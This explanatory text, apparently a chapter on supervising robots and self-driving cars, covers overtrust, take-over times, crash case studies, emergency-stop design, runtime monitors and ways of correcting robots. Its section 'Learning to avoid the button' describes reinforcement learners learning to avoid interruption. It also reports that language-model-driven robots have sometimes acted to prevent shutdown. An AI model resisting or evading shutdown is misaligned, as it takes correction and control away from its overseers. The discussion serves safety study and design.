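A supervisor may also rely on a machine more than its performance justifies. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues had 26 people follow a guide robot through a building, then set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot again, although half had seen it navigate badly minutes earlier. Some may have guessed that the experimenters would not put them in real danger, so fewer people might follow the robot in a real fire.

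People who trust a machine too much check it less. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) calls this "automation complacency" and cites research showing that people are worse at detecting the failures of systems that rarely fail. Making a robot more reliable can therefore make its supervisor less likely to catch the errors that remain, which offsets part of the gain in safety.

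### How long it takes to step in

Studies of automated cars have measured how quickly people can take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, count take-over time from the car's request until the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Their review includes these averages:

| Drivers and conditions | Average take-over time |
|---|---|
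| 1,143 take-overs reported by four manufacturers | 1.14 seconds |
| 520 take-overs from published studies | 2.72 seconds |
| Young drivers, urgent request, light traffic | 2.58 seconds |
| Young drivers, urgent request, heavy traffic | 3.52 seconds |
| Young drivers who were reading, no urgency | 3.61 seconds |
| Older drivers who were reading, no urgency | 4.33 seconds |

An average is a poor guide to how much time a driver needs, because some people take much longer. Averages in the published studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 45 miles an hour, a car travels about 55 metres in 2.72 seconds and about 400 metres in 19.79 seconds.

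Giving everyone 20 seconds' warning would not solve this. Liang and colleagues find that drivers with too little time tend to overreact, while those warned very early may treat the warning as a false alarm. They propose predicting how long each driver will need and adding a buffer. The car would then have to assess its driver and predict when it will run into difficulty, but it can't always predict that.

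Braking doesn't end the danger immediately either. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 real take-overs from cars that steer and control their speed while the driver watches the road. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the cars came closer to a collision in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the switch. The take-overs may not have made things worse, since drivers often step in because a gap is already shrinking. But because the danger can keep rising after a take-over, a person needs to start acting well before the last possible moment.

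### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own experimental driving system and employed Rafaela Vasquez to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Safety driver |
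|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Driving at about 44 miles an hour | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the label repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down; looks up at about 1.0 |
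| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers also had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, and they relied on the safety driver to handle real emergencies. If a crash was unavoidable, the system would not brake hard even to reduce the impact.

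Vasquez had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Records from her phone's video service show that the phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports her lawyers' claim that the programme was only playing on the passenger seat and that she was looking at work messages on another phone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash, and concluded that Vasquez could probably have avoided or softened it. This conclusion is reasonable, because an attentive safety driver would already have been watching the road, even though many drivers take about that long to respond to a request and Vasquez received none until 0.2 seconds before impact.

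Uber had made such inattention more likely. Its cars originally carried two people, but about five months before the crash the company cut this to one, which let it run more cars. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the automation on. The cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 drivers breaking the phone policy. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others.

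The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

### The Waymo car and the school bus

Vasquez missed a danger she was supposed to spot herself. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car alerted a person to a danger, and the person gave the wrong answer. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

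The car, which had no passengers, stopped for a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, although Texas law requires drivers to remain stopped in this situation. Another driver followed. Nobody was hurt.

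The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave that answer. Four drivers had just ignored the signals, which may have made "No" seem plausible. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent held an American driving licence, but Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines is an unlikely explanation, given the agent's location.

The senator's office also saw the case as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. That protection is weakest when a car asks for help, because it usually asks about something it can't settle for itself and so can't reliably tell when the answer is wrong. In this case, the car had stopped correctly, but it asked for help, was wrongly told "No", and then made an illegal manoeuvre.

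Waymo had recently dealt with a different cause of the same behaviour. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's cars are programmed not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted other vehicles' behaviour, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 resulting citations and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November, it updated every affected car so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over keeping out of its way.

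The January incident came eight weeks after the update, and the recall report does not mention remote assistants. The update could not guarantee correct answers from people, and it may not have fully corrected the software either. In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the remedy was adequate because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Austin's schools had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). NHTSA has not said how many of the later incidents involved a remote agent's answer, a count that would show whether the software or the supervision needs more work.

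### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that human operators can absorb the blame when automated systems fail, protecting the technology's reputation much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, public accounts emphasised the operators' errors, although the system's design had limited what the operators understood and could do.

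Vasquez fits this description in part. Her lawyer told the court that a crash was bound to happen eventually with only one person in the car, while the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, finds it inexplicable that the NTSB recognised the loss of vigilance as inevitable after so many routine trips and still named her as the probable cause. But Vasquez had more control than Elish assumes such operators have. She could see the road and had a working brake, and Uber's rules forbade using a phone. A person can deserve blame for ignoring a job that few people could do well for long, even if the company that designed the job deserves more.

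Elish's description would better fit a technician who supervises ten hospital robots through cameras. If a robot hits a visitor two seconds after turning a corner, the hospital's records will show that a supervisor was on duty and did nothing, but they may omit that the technician was helping another robot at the time.

### When oversight rules make a bad system acceptable

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He found that people generally can't do what the policies expect, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. The policies can then do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and to shift responsibility to its front-line staff.

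Green proposes that an agency must first justify using the algorithm at all, and then give evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public should be able to review both before the agency goes ahead. He was writing mainly about software that advises officials, who can take time over a decision. His argument seems stronger for robots, whose supervisors may have only two seconds to decide.

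Supervision can still be useful when supervisors make mistakes. In the off-switch game, a human veto was worth having as long as the human's error rate stayed below a certain limit. Green's proposal would require the hospital to find out whether its technicians stay below that limit, for instance by staging harmless faults during ordinary shifts and counting how many they catch. If they catch three in ten, the hospital can't rely on them to make a dangerous robot safe.

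### What helps

Some of the oldest evidence on attention supports giving supervisors breaks. Klein and Feltmate report that Mackworth found a half-hour rest or a telephone call in the middle of a watch could reduce or eliminate the decline in attention, but urging people to concentrate had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes also greatly reduced the decline. Companies schedule breaks much less often. After the crash, Uber limited safety drivers to four hours at the wheel per shift, with a compulsory break after two, and May Mobility gives its remote staff a break after 75 minutes. Most of the decline happens before these breaks. A hospital could rotate its technicians every 20 or 30 minutes, and European machinery law already calls for designers to avoid monitoring that requires long concentration.

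Telling people how well they were doing also helped in Mackworth's experiments. A supervisor of real robots seldom gets this feedback, because nobody knows which faults the supervisor missed. Staged faults would provide that feedback and make faults less rare.

Alerts save a little time. In one study that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers who were watching a video took over in 2.42 seconds after a visual alert and 1.88 seconds when the alert also included vibration. An alert about a hazard helps only if the machine detects the hazard in time, which Uber's car did not. Uber later installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. The chime doesn't depend on the car detecting a hazard. The NTSB welcomed the camera but gave no figures on whether it reduced inattention.

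Some evidence also supports practice. Klein and Feltmate mention an early report that watchers caught more targets and raised fewer false alarms from one day to the next. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that supervisors should practise diagnosing faults and choosing what to do, as well as using the controls. Training improves what people do when they are paying attention. But Vasquez had completed three weeks of training that included motorised dummies crossing the road, and the NTSB found that neither her experience nor her knowledge of the system was a factor.

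Explanations of what a machine is about to do can help or harm, depending on what they include. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (2015), Koo, Kwac and colleagues tested spoken messages in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking") drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") drove better and liked the messages more. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. For a hospital robot, "patient ahead" would probably be more useful to the technician than "turning left", though results from a car simulator may not apply to a control room.

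Better default behaviour does not depend on anyone paying attention. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking because its radar and the radar in Uber's own system could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated how its braking would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results on a closed course with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash, Uber solved the interference problem and left the Volvo's braking on.

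A Waymo car could stay behind a school bus until its own sensors confirmed that the stop arms had retracted, whatever a remote agent said. If the bus had broken down with its arms out, the car might block the road for a long time, so someone would need a way to release it. Waymo could require a second agent to agree before the car moved, which would have little downside beyond a short delay.

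## Stopping a robot safely

A supervisor who notices a fault in time must still stop the robot without causing an accident. A cart on a flat floor mostly needs good brakes to stop safely. But a robot that is balancing on two legs, holding a patient or standing in traffic may do more harm by stopping than by carrying on for a few more seconds.

### From the button to standstill

Suppose a nurse sees the hospital robot rolling towards a visitor at one metre a second and reaches for the red button on its casing. The nurse takes about a second to react and press it, and the robot travels a metre in that time. The button interrupts two electrical circuits. Current normally flows through both, so a broken wire stops the robot just as the button does. A small safety controller detects the change and makes the motors brake perhaps a tenth of a second later. If the robot then slows by 2 metres a second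 every second, it stops after another half a second.

A robot moving at speed v, with a delay t before braking and a deceleration a, travels a total of

v × t + v² / (2a)

In this case the stopping distance is 1.1 + 0.25 = 1.35 metres, and the robot travels one metre of that while the nurse reacts. At 2 metres a second the stopping distance more than doubles, to 3.2 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Better brakes would save only a few centimetres at the lower speed and might spill the patients' meals.

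An emergency stop button has to override all other controls. In the manual for one of its factory arms, ABB defines an emergency stop as a state that takes precedence over them, cuts power to the motors and lasts until someone resets it by hand. Resetting the button doesn't restart the arm. Someone must also press a separate "Motors On" button, so the arm can't start moving while a person is still leaning into it.

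People working within a robot arm's reach may not have time to find a stop button. Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* describes a handheld switch with three positions. The arm moves only while the person holds the switch in the middle position, so it stops if they are startled and either let go or squeeze harder.

### The three stop categories

An international standard for electrical equipment defines three ways to stop a machine. The last column shows how Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer, uses them.

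| Category | What happens | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | A fault, or a breach of a safety limit |
| 1 | The motors bring the robot to a controlled stop, then power goes off | The emergency stop button |
| 2 | The motors bring the robot to a controlled stop, and power stays on to hold it there | Someone enters an area that a laser scanner or light curtain guards |

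A category 0 stop works even if the robot's motion software has crashed. However, every joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its planned path, as Universal Robots' *Glossary* warns. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path while it slows down, but only if the motor control still works. A category 2 stop lets the robot resume quickly, but the motors stay powered, so a safety system has to check that the robot is standing still. Manufacturers don't agree on which category the red button should trigger. ABB's default is category 0, although its manual says category 1 is preferable.

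Engineers keep the stop circuit separate from the learned model that chooses the movements, partly because the model itself may have failed. For example, if it classifies a visitor as open floor, it will not brake for that person.

The other reason is that engineers can show a simple circuit to be reliable. The American company Agility Robotics makes Digit, a two-legged humanoid robot for warehouses and factories. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit's safety controller meets "performance level d", a grade that allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers can calculate this rate from the failure rates of a few well-understood parts and from the fact that two channels check each other. For a learned model, they would have to rely on testing, and by the 3/n rule for error-free trials they would need about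 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. Digit robots have logged just over 65,000 hours with customers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Even if all of those hours were faultless, they would show only that dangerous failures happen less than about once every 22,000 hours.

### When standing still is dangerous

Stopping a robot can hurt someone even when the stop command works correctly. If a motor keeps a gripper closed, cutting the power makes it drop whatever it is holding. If a spring keeps it closed, the gripper holds on, which stops a tray of medicines from falling but could also trap a patient's fingers. ABB's emergency stop keeps the manual brake-release circuits powered so that people can still move a stopped arm, for instance off somebody it has pinned.

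Designers therefore have to specify a safe state, one in which the robot can remain without causing further danger. The safe state depends on the task and often on the moment. Before the hospital robot lifts a patient, it can stand still. Halfway through the lift, locking the brakes would leave the patient hanging until staff worked out how to release them. The safe state is then the patient back on the bed, and the robot needs power to get there. A self-driving car can usually stop safely at the side of the road, but not in the middle of a junction, as drivers found during the San Francisco blackout.

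### Robots that need power to stand

A walking robot stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance. If someone cuts the power, it falls and can hit anyone within about its own height. The ordinary emergency stop, which engineers designed for robot arms bolted to the floor, can therefore create a new hazard.

Agility Robotics recounts in *Built for the Real World* that an early safety controller sat outside its Digit robot, which fell over when communication with the controller failed. The company then put a safety controller on board to step in if the main software had a bug or made a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Even then, Digit had to work behind barriers. Agility's chief business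 officer complained to Bloomberg that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs plexiglass walls measuring 10 by 20 feet.

Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without the walls. It uses cameras and an onboard AI chip to look for people. When it detects someone, it moves out of the way, stands still or sits down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which it drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. Kneeling is a sensible safe state for a legged robot because it then has less far to fall if it loses power. Digit 5 also gives visible and audible warnings before it moves. Even so, Bloomberg's report calls legged humanoids less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels.

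The design also weakens the separation between safety and learning, because the robot kneels only if an AI system detects the person, however reliable the kneeling itself may be. Agility acknowledges that such systems need measured failure rates, ways to detect their own failures, and monitoring after the robot goes into use. A promotional video provides none of this. A buyer would need to know how often Digit 5 misses someone who is crouching, carrying a large box or half hidden behind a shelf.

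No published safety standard yet covers balancing robots in factories. BSI, the British standards body, explained in its proposal for one that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, while the standard for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of robots moving around. The proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* listed it in mid-2026 as a committee draft under consultation, with several rounds of review and voting left before publication. DIN, the German standards body, opened a project in March 2026 to adopt it in Europe.

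The standard will apply only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access, a narrower scope than its title suggests. It leaves out homes, medical robots and robots that an operator steers remotely. It would not cover a walking robot on a hospital ward or, based on Counterpoint's figures, most humanoids now on sale. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that safety standards lag behind the technology.

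### When the connection fails

Unlike a wired stop button, a wireless one does nothing when the network is down. The usual remedy is for the control station to send the robot a short "carry on" message many times a second. If the messages cease, the robot begins to stop on its own. If they come every tenth of a second and the robot tolerates two missing ones, a cart moving at a metre a second travels about 30 centimetres before it begins to brake. Tolerating more missing messages lengthens that distance, but tolerating fewer makes the cart stop more often where the Wi-Fi is poor.

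Digit makes a category 1 stop when it loses communication. That suits a robot in a fenced work area, but a hospital cart that did the same might stop in a fire doorway. The cart could instead drive slowly to the nearest parking bay, if its own sensors and brakes can keep people safe on the way. If the hospital relies on the technician to spot dangers that the robot misses, the cart shouldn't move without the link. The robot lifting a patient should put the patient down. Each robot must store its plan on board, because nobody can send it instructions once the connection is lost.

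### Runtime monitors

Many dangers develop too quickly for anyone to press a stop button. A runtime monitor is a small program that checks the robot's situation many times a second and can take control away from the learned model. One common version, called the Simplex architecture, has three parts: a complex controller that does the work well but can't be fully verified, a simple controller that does little but has been proved safe under stated conditions, and a rule for switching from the first to the second.

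The rule has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent a collision. Suppose the hospital cart's simple controller only brakes. With no human reaction to wait for, the cart needs 0.6 seconds and 35 centimetres to stop from one metre a second. A visitor walking towards it at 1.5 metres a second covers another 90 centimetres in that time. The monitor must start braking when the visitor is 1.25 metres away, plus a margin for sensor error. Until then, the learned model can steer the cart in any way. Engineers can retrain the model without repeating the proof, because the proof doesn't depend on how the model works.

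However, a cautious monitor interrupts constantly. In a corridor two metres wide, someone is often within 1.25 metres, so the cart would hardly move. It could instead slow to half a metre a second, which reduces that distance to about 0.64 metres by the same calculation. Walking robots are harder because their backup controller has to keep them balanced, so it can't be very simple.

A monitor also cannot detect dangers that its sensors miss, and the proof covers only the dangers that engineers have described. If they have chosen the wrong safe state, the system will still put the robot into it.

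### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from investigations that Cruise commissioned.

The woman was crossing against the signal when a human driver in the next lane struck her, threw her into the taxi's path, and fled.

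| Seconds from the taxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The woman enters the taxi's lane; braking now would have avoided her |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 miles an hour; its software registers a collision from the side |
| 0.23 | A front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see it already pulling over |
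| 5.8 | The software detects a slipping wheel and begins to slow the taxi |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, with a tyre on at least one of her legs |

The taxi had dragged the woman about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. One of the taxi's cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software did not identify them as a person's. The taxi stopped because her body was making a wheel spin, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. Otherwise, it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

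Pulling over was a safety manoeuvre meant to bring the taxi to a "minimal risk condition", SAE's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the risk is not guaranteed to be minimal. Pulling over made sense for the minor side collision the software registered, but was terrible for the accident that had actually occurred. Koopman speculates that criticism of earlier Cruise taxis for blocking traffic pushed the designers towards clearing the road quickly.

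The taxi stood still for a twentieth of a second, which was too short for anyone to step in. Koopman recommends a short wait for remote assistance after any detected collision. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging altogether. The wait would have been short, since remote staff connected little more than three seconds after the first stop. One of them recalled seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet.

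Waiting helps only if the person gives the right answer, and people can get it wrong, as the Waymo agent in Austin did when they missed a school bus's signals. So the taxi should stay where it is unless someone confirms that nobody is underneath or close by, and a lack of reply should never count as permission. The case for waiting is weaker on a motorway, where other vehicles might hit a stationary car at speed, than on a city street with a limit of 25 miles an hour, where a blocked lane is a minor problem.

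Cruise lost its California permits three weeks later, largely because it had not volunteered information about the dragging to regulators. It recalled 950 vehicles, and its chief executive resigned.

### Learning to avoid the button

All these designs depend on the robot doing nothing to prevent a stop. In the off-switch game, a robot left its off switch enabled because it was uncertain what people wanted. A robot that learns by trial and error poses a different problem because it may learn that being stopped reduces its reward.

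*Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Orseau and Armstrong, gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Counting these interruptions, working outside earns at most 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owners wanted the boxes carried in and had set the rewards correctly.

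Whether this happens depends partly on the learning rule. In reinforcement learning, a robot keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step it moves the estimate towards a target made up of the reward r it has just received and the value of the new situation s′. A factor γ, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Two standard rules calculate the target differently:

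- **Q-learning:** r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′ available in s′
- **Sarsa:** r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the robot actually takes next

We can apply numbers from one of Orseau and Armstrong's proofs to the hospital cart. The cart can reach the pharmacy through a ward, earning 1 at each step, or through the basement, earning 0.9. Each reward counts half as much as the one before (γ = 0.5). Without interruptions, the ward is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, and the basement 1.8. If nurses stop the cart at least half the time once it is in the ward, and it earns nothing for that step, the ward is worth at most 1 + ¼ + ½ = 1.75, less than the basement.

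Sarsa updates its estimate using the action the cart actually took next, which was often to stand still because a nurse had pressed the button. Its estimate for the ward falls below 1.8, and the cart learns to take the basement, where nobody stops it. Q-learning uses the best action available in the ward, which is to drive on, even if a nurse has just stopped the cart. Its estimate stays at 2, and the cart keeps using the ward. Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if, in the long run, it behaves as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa doesn't. They repair Sarsa by calculating the target with an action that its own policy would have chosen, instead of the one the button forced.

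The proof relies on treating a stop as an action imposed on the robot. If a nurse instead picks the cart up and puts it back in the basement, the cart's data show that entering the ward leads to the basement, and Q-learning, too, will learn to avoid the ward. Deleting the interrupted episodes doesn't reliably solve this, since it is likely to introduce its own bias. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes switching the robot's inputs to a simulation when someone presses the button, so that it keeps collecting simulated rewards while the real machine stands still. This would require a convincing simulation of the ward. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) examines a further complication with several robots, which is that stopping one can change what the whole group learns.

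Another condition, that the stop button must sometimes fail, is harder to accept in a machine that can injure people. If nurses stop the cart every time it reaches the top of a staircase, it can't learn what lies beyond, and the proof that it learns the best behaviour fails. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let some presses have no effect, and make this rarer over time. Under one schedule that they prove sufficient, with its constant set to 1, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps. A smaller constant reduces the failures but slows the learning. A hospital would surely prefer a button that always works, even if the cart then never learns about stairs.

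The result also doesn't extend easily to current robots. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether it holds for methods that adjust a robot's behaviour directly instead of estimating values, and developers often use such methods when they train vision-language-action models with reinforcement learning. A model trained only to imitate examples has no reward that being stopped could reduce, but it may have copied unwanted behaviour from its data. In recent tests, robots driven by language models have sometimes acted to prevent people from shutting them down.

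Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* treats the problem as part of corrigibility, the broader aim of building systems that let their makers correct mistakes in them. For stopping a robot, the best protection is a circuit that cuts the motors without going through the model, because the model can't learn to bypass a circuit it can't reach. But the circuit doesn't prevent a cart from learning to go through the basement, where it meets no one who might press the button.

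## Correcting a robot and changing how it behaves later

Stopping a robot ends one mistake, but the robot will probably repeat it unless somebody changes how it behaves. If a nurse pushes a delivery robot's arm, the correction may affect only that delivery, while a software update may change a thousand robots for years. Longer-lasting changes are usually harder to make, test and undo.

### Settings

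The easiest things to change are settings, such as the robot's top speed, the areas it may enter and the tasks it may do. If the hospital opens a ward for patients with dementia, the technician can halve the cart's top speed there, keep it out at night and stop it from carrying medicines. Halving the speed cuts the cart's stopping distance from 1.35 metres to about 0.6 but doubles the time it takes to cross the ward.

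Settings are outside the learned model, so the technician can change them in seconds and restore the old values exactly. A temporary setting can also expire automatically, so a closure meant for one afternoon doesn't confuse the next shift. But settings only restrict the robot, so they can't teach it to approach a frightened patient from the front. Zones also depend on the robot knowing where it is, and a cart that misjudges its position may apply the wrong ward's speed limit.

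### A push on the arm

A person next to the robot can correct it by hand. Suppose the hospital robot carries a patient's coffee too high above the table, so the patient pushes the arm down. Most robot arms that work near people yield to a push like a spring and then return to their planned path, so the patient would have to keep pushing.

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat the push as evidence about what the person wants. Their robot measures features of each possible path, such as how close the cup stays to the table and how upright it is. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and takes the path with the highest total. A push suggests that the weights are wrong. The software estimates the path the person wanted by bending the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push, with the same start and end. It then updates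 each weight:

new weight = old weight + α × (feature on the person's path − feature on the robot's path)

The constant α sets how far one push can move a weight.

The rule follows from assuming that the person's path is better than the robot's. Let θ be the list of weights and ΔΦ the features of the person's path minus those of the robot's. The robot chooses the θ that maximizes θ·ΔΦ, the margin by which the person's path scores higher, minus a penalty for moving far from the old weights, |θ − θ_old|² / (2α). Setting the derivative to zero gives the rule above, θ = θ_old + αΔΦ.

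Suppose α is 0.5, and the weights on closeness to the table and uprightness are 0 and 0.5. The patient's push raises closeness from 0.2 to 0.6, but it tips the cup, which lowers uprightness from 0.9 to 0.8. The weight on closeness rises to 0.2, as the patient wanted, but the weight on uprightness falls to 0.45, so the robot will be slightly less careful not to spill the coffee.

Losey and colleagues therefore tested a second version that changes only the weight of the feature that the push altered most. In the example, it would raise the weight on closeness and leave the weight on uprightness unchanged. They simulated a clumsy person who tended to pull the cup towards their own body. This person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.2 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.6 when it updated only one.

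They also ran two studies with a real arm. In one, ten people corrected a robot that tipped a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. Correcting a robot that learned from pushes took less force and time than correcting one that only yielded to them. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the learning robot's understanding of their wishes at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the other. They did not find it more predictable, which matters because a supervisor has to anticipate what a robot will do next.

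In the other study, twelve people compared the two learning rules. Updating one weight at a time gave better results when both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong. When only the height was wrong, this rule protected the cup's angle but learned the height less accurately. Nearly all the participants in both studies had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them what the robot should do. Patients with their own preferences might therefore give less consistent corrections.

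The method works only for features that the robot already measures. If the robot's designers left out the distance to a patient's drip line, no number of pushes will teach the robot to avoid the line. A vision-language-action model doesn't have a short list of weights like this, so a push can't adjust it in the same way.

### A spoken correction

A nurse can instead say, "Keep the cup lower." This instruction names the feature to change, so the robot doesn't have to infer whether the nurse meant the height or the angle. Unlike a push, though, it doesn't specify how much lower the cup should be.

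Spoken corrections suit robots that already plan in language. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's latest robots divide the work between two models. One talks with people, plans the steps and tracks progress, and the other turns each step into movement. A nurse's correction can change the plan without any retraining, but it lasts only while the software keeps it in the planning model's instructions. If the robot starts the next delivery with new instructions, the nurse has to repeat the correction. Even when the correction is still there, the movement model may not follow it precisely.

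### Learning from interventions

To change what a learned model does on its own, engineers usually have to retrain it. The simplest method is to show it more examples of people doing the task well, but these examples contain few mistakes, so the model learns little about how to recover from one. Suppose a robot errs at 1% of steps in familiar situations, and its first error leaves it in an unfamiliar situation where every later step also goes wrong. Over 100 steps, it would make an average of 37 errors, compared with one if it recovered after each error.

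Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The robot acts, gets into its own kinds of trouble, and an expert labels what it should have done. In a 2019 version called human-gated DAgger, the person takes over instead. For the hospital robot, the loop would work like this:

1. The robot clears a bedside table using its current model.
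2. Its gripper starts to slip off a cup. The technician sees this and takes over by teleoperation.
3. The technician grips the cup again and hands control back. The software records the camera images and the technician's movements.
4. Engineers add the recording to the training data and retrain the model.
5. The robot tries again. It now recovers from this kind of slip, but gets into other difficulties, which produce new corrections.

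Engineers now combine this loop with reinforcement learning. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe a vision-language-action model from the American company Physical Intelligence that learns from demonstrations, human corrections and its own unaided attempts. They found that corrections alone were not enough, because taking over disrupts the task, even experts intervene inconsistently, and a correction can't improve subtler qualities such as overall speed.

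Their method therefore needs a way to tell which of the robot's own movements were good. People first mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network learns from these marks to predict how many steps remain until the task is done. Suppose it predicts 200 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 120. The robot has done 80 steps' worth of work in 50, so its movements were better than expected. If the robot drops the cup, the predicted number of steps rises. The software compares each gain or loss with a threshold to label the movement "positive" or "negative", and the main model trains on all the movements and their labels. When the robot is later used, the model is given the label "positive", so it tends to produce the better kind of movement.

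On the two hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, adding this experience more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Amin and colleagues also report how much data some of the improvements took:

| Task | Data collected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, without human corrections | 50% more completions per hour; over 90% success |
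| Assembling boxes | Two rounds, each with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human interventions | Twice as many completions per hour; about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
| Folding one T-shirt with its collar facing up | Two rounds of 600 attempts, without human corrections | 97% success |

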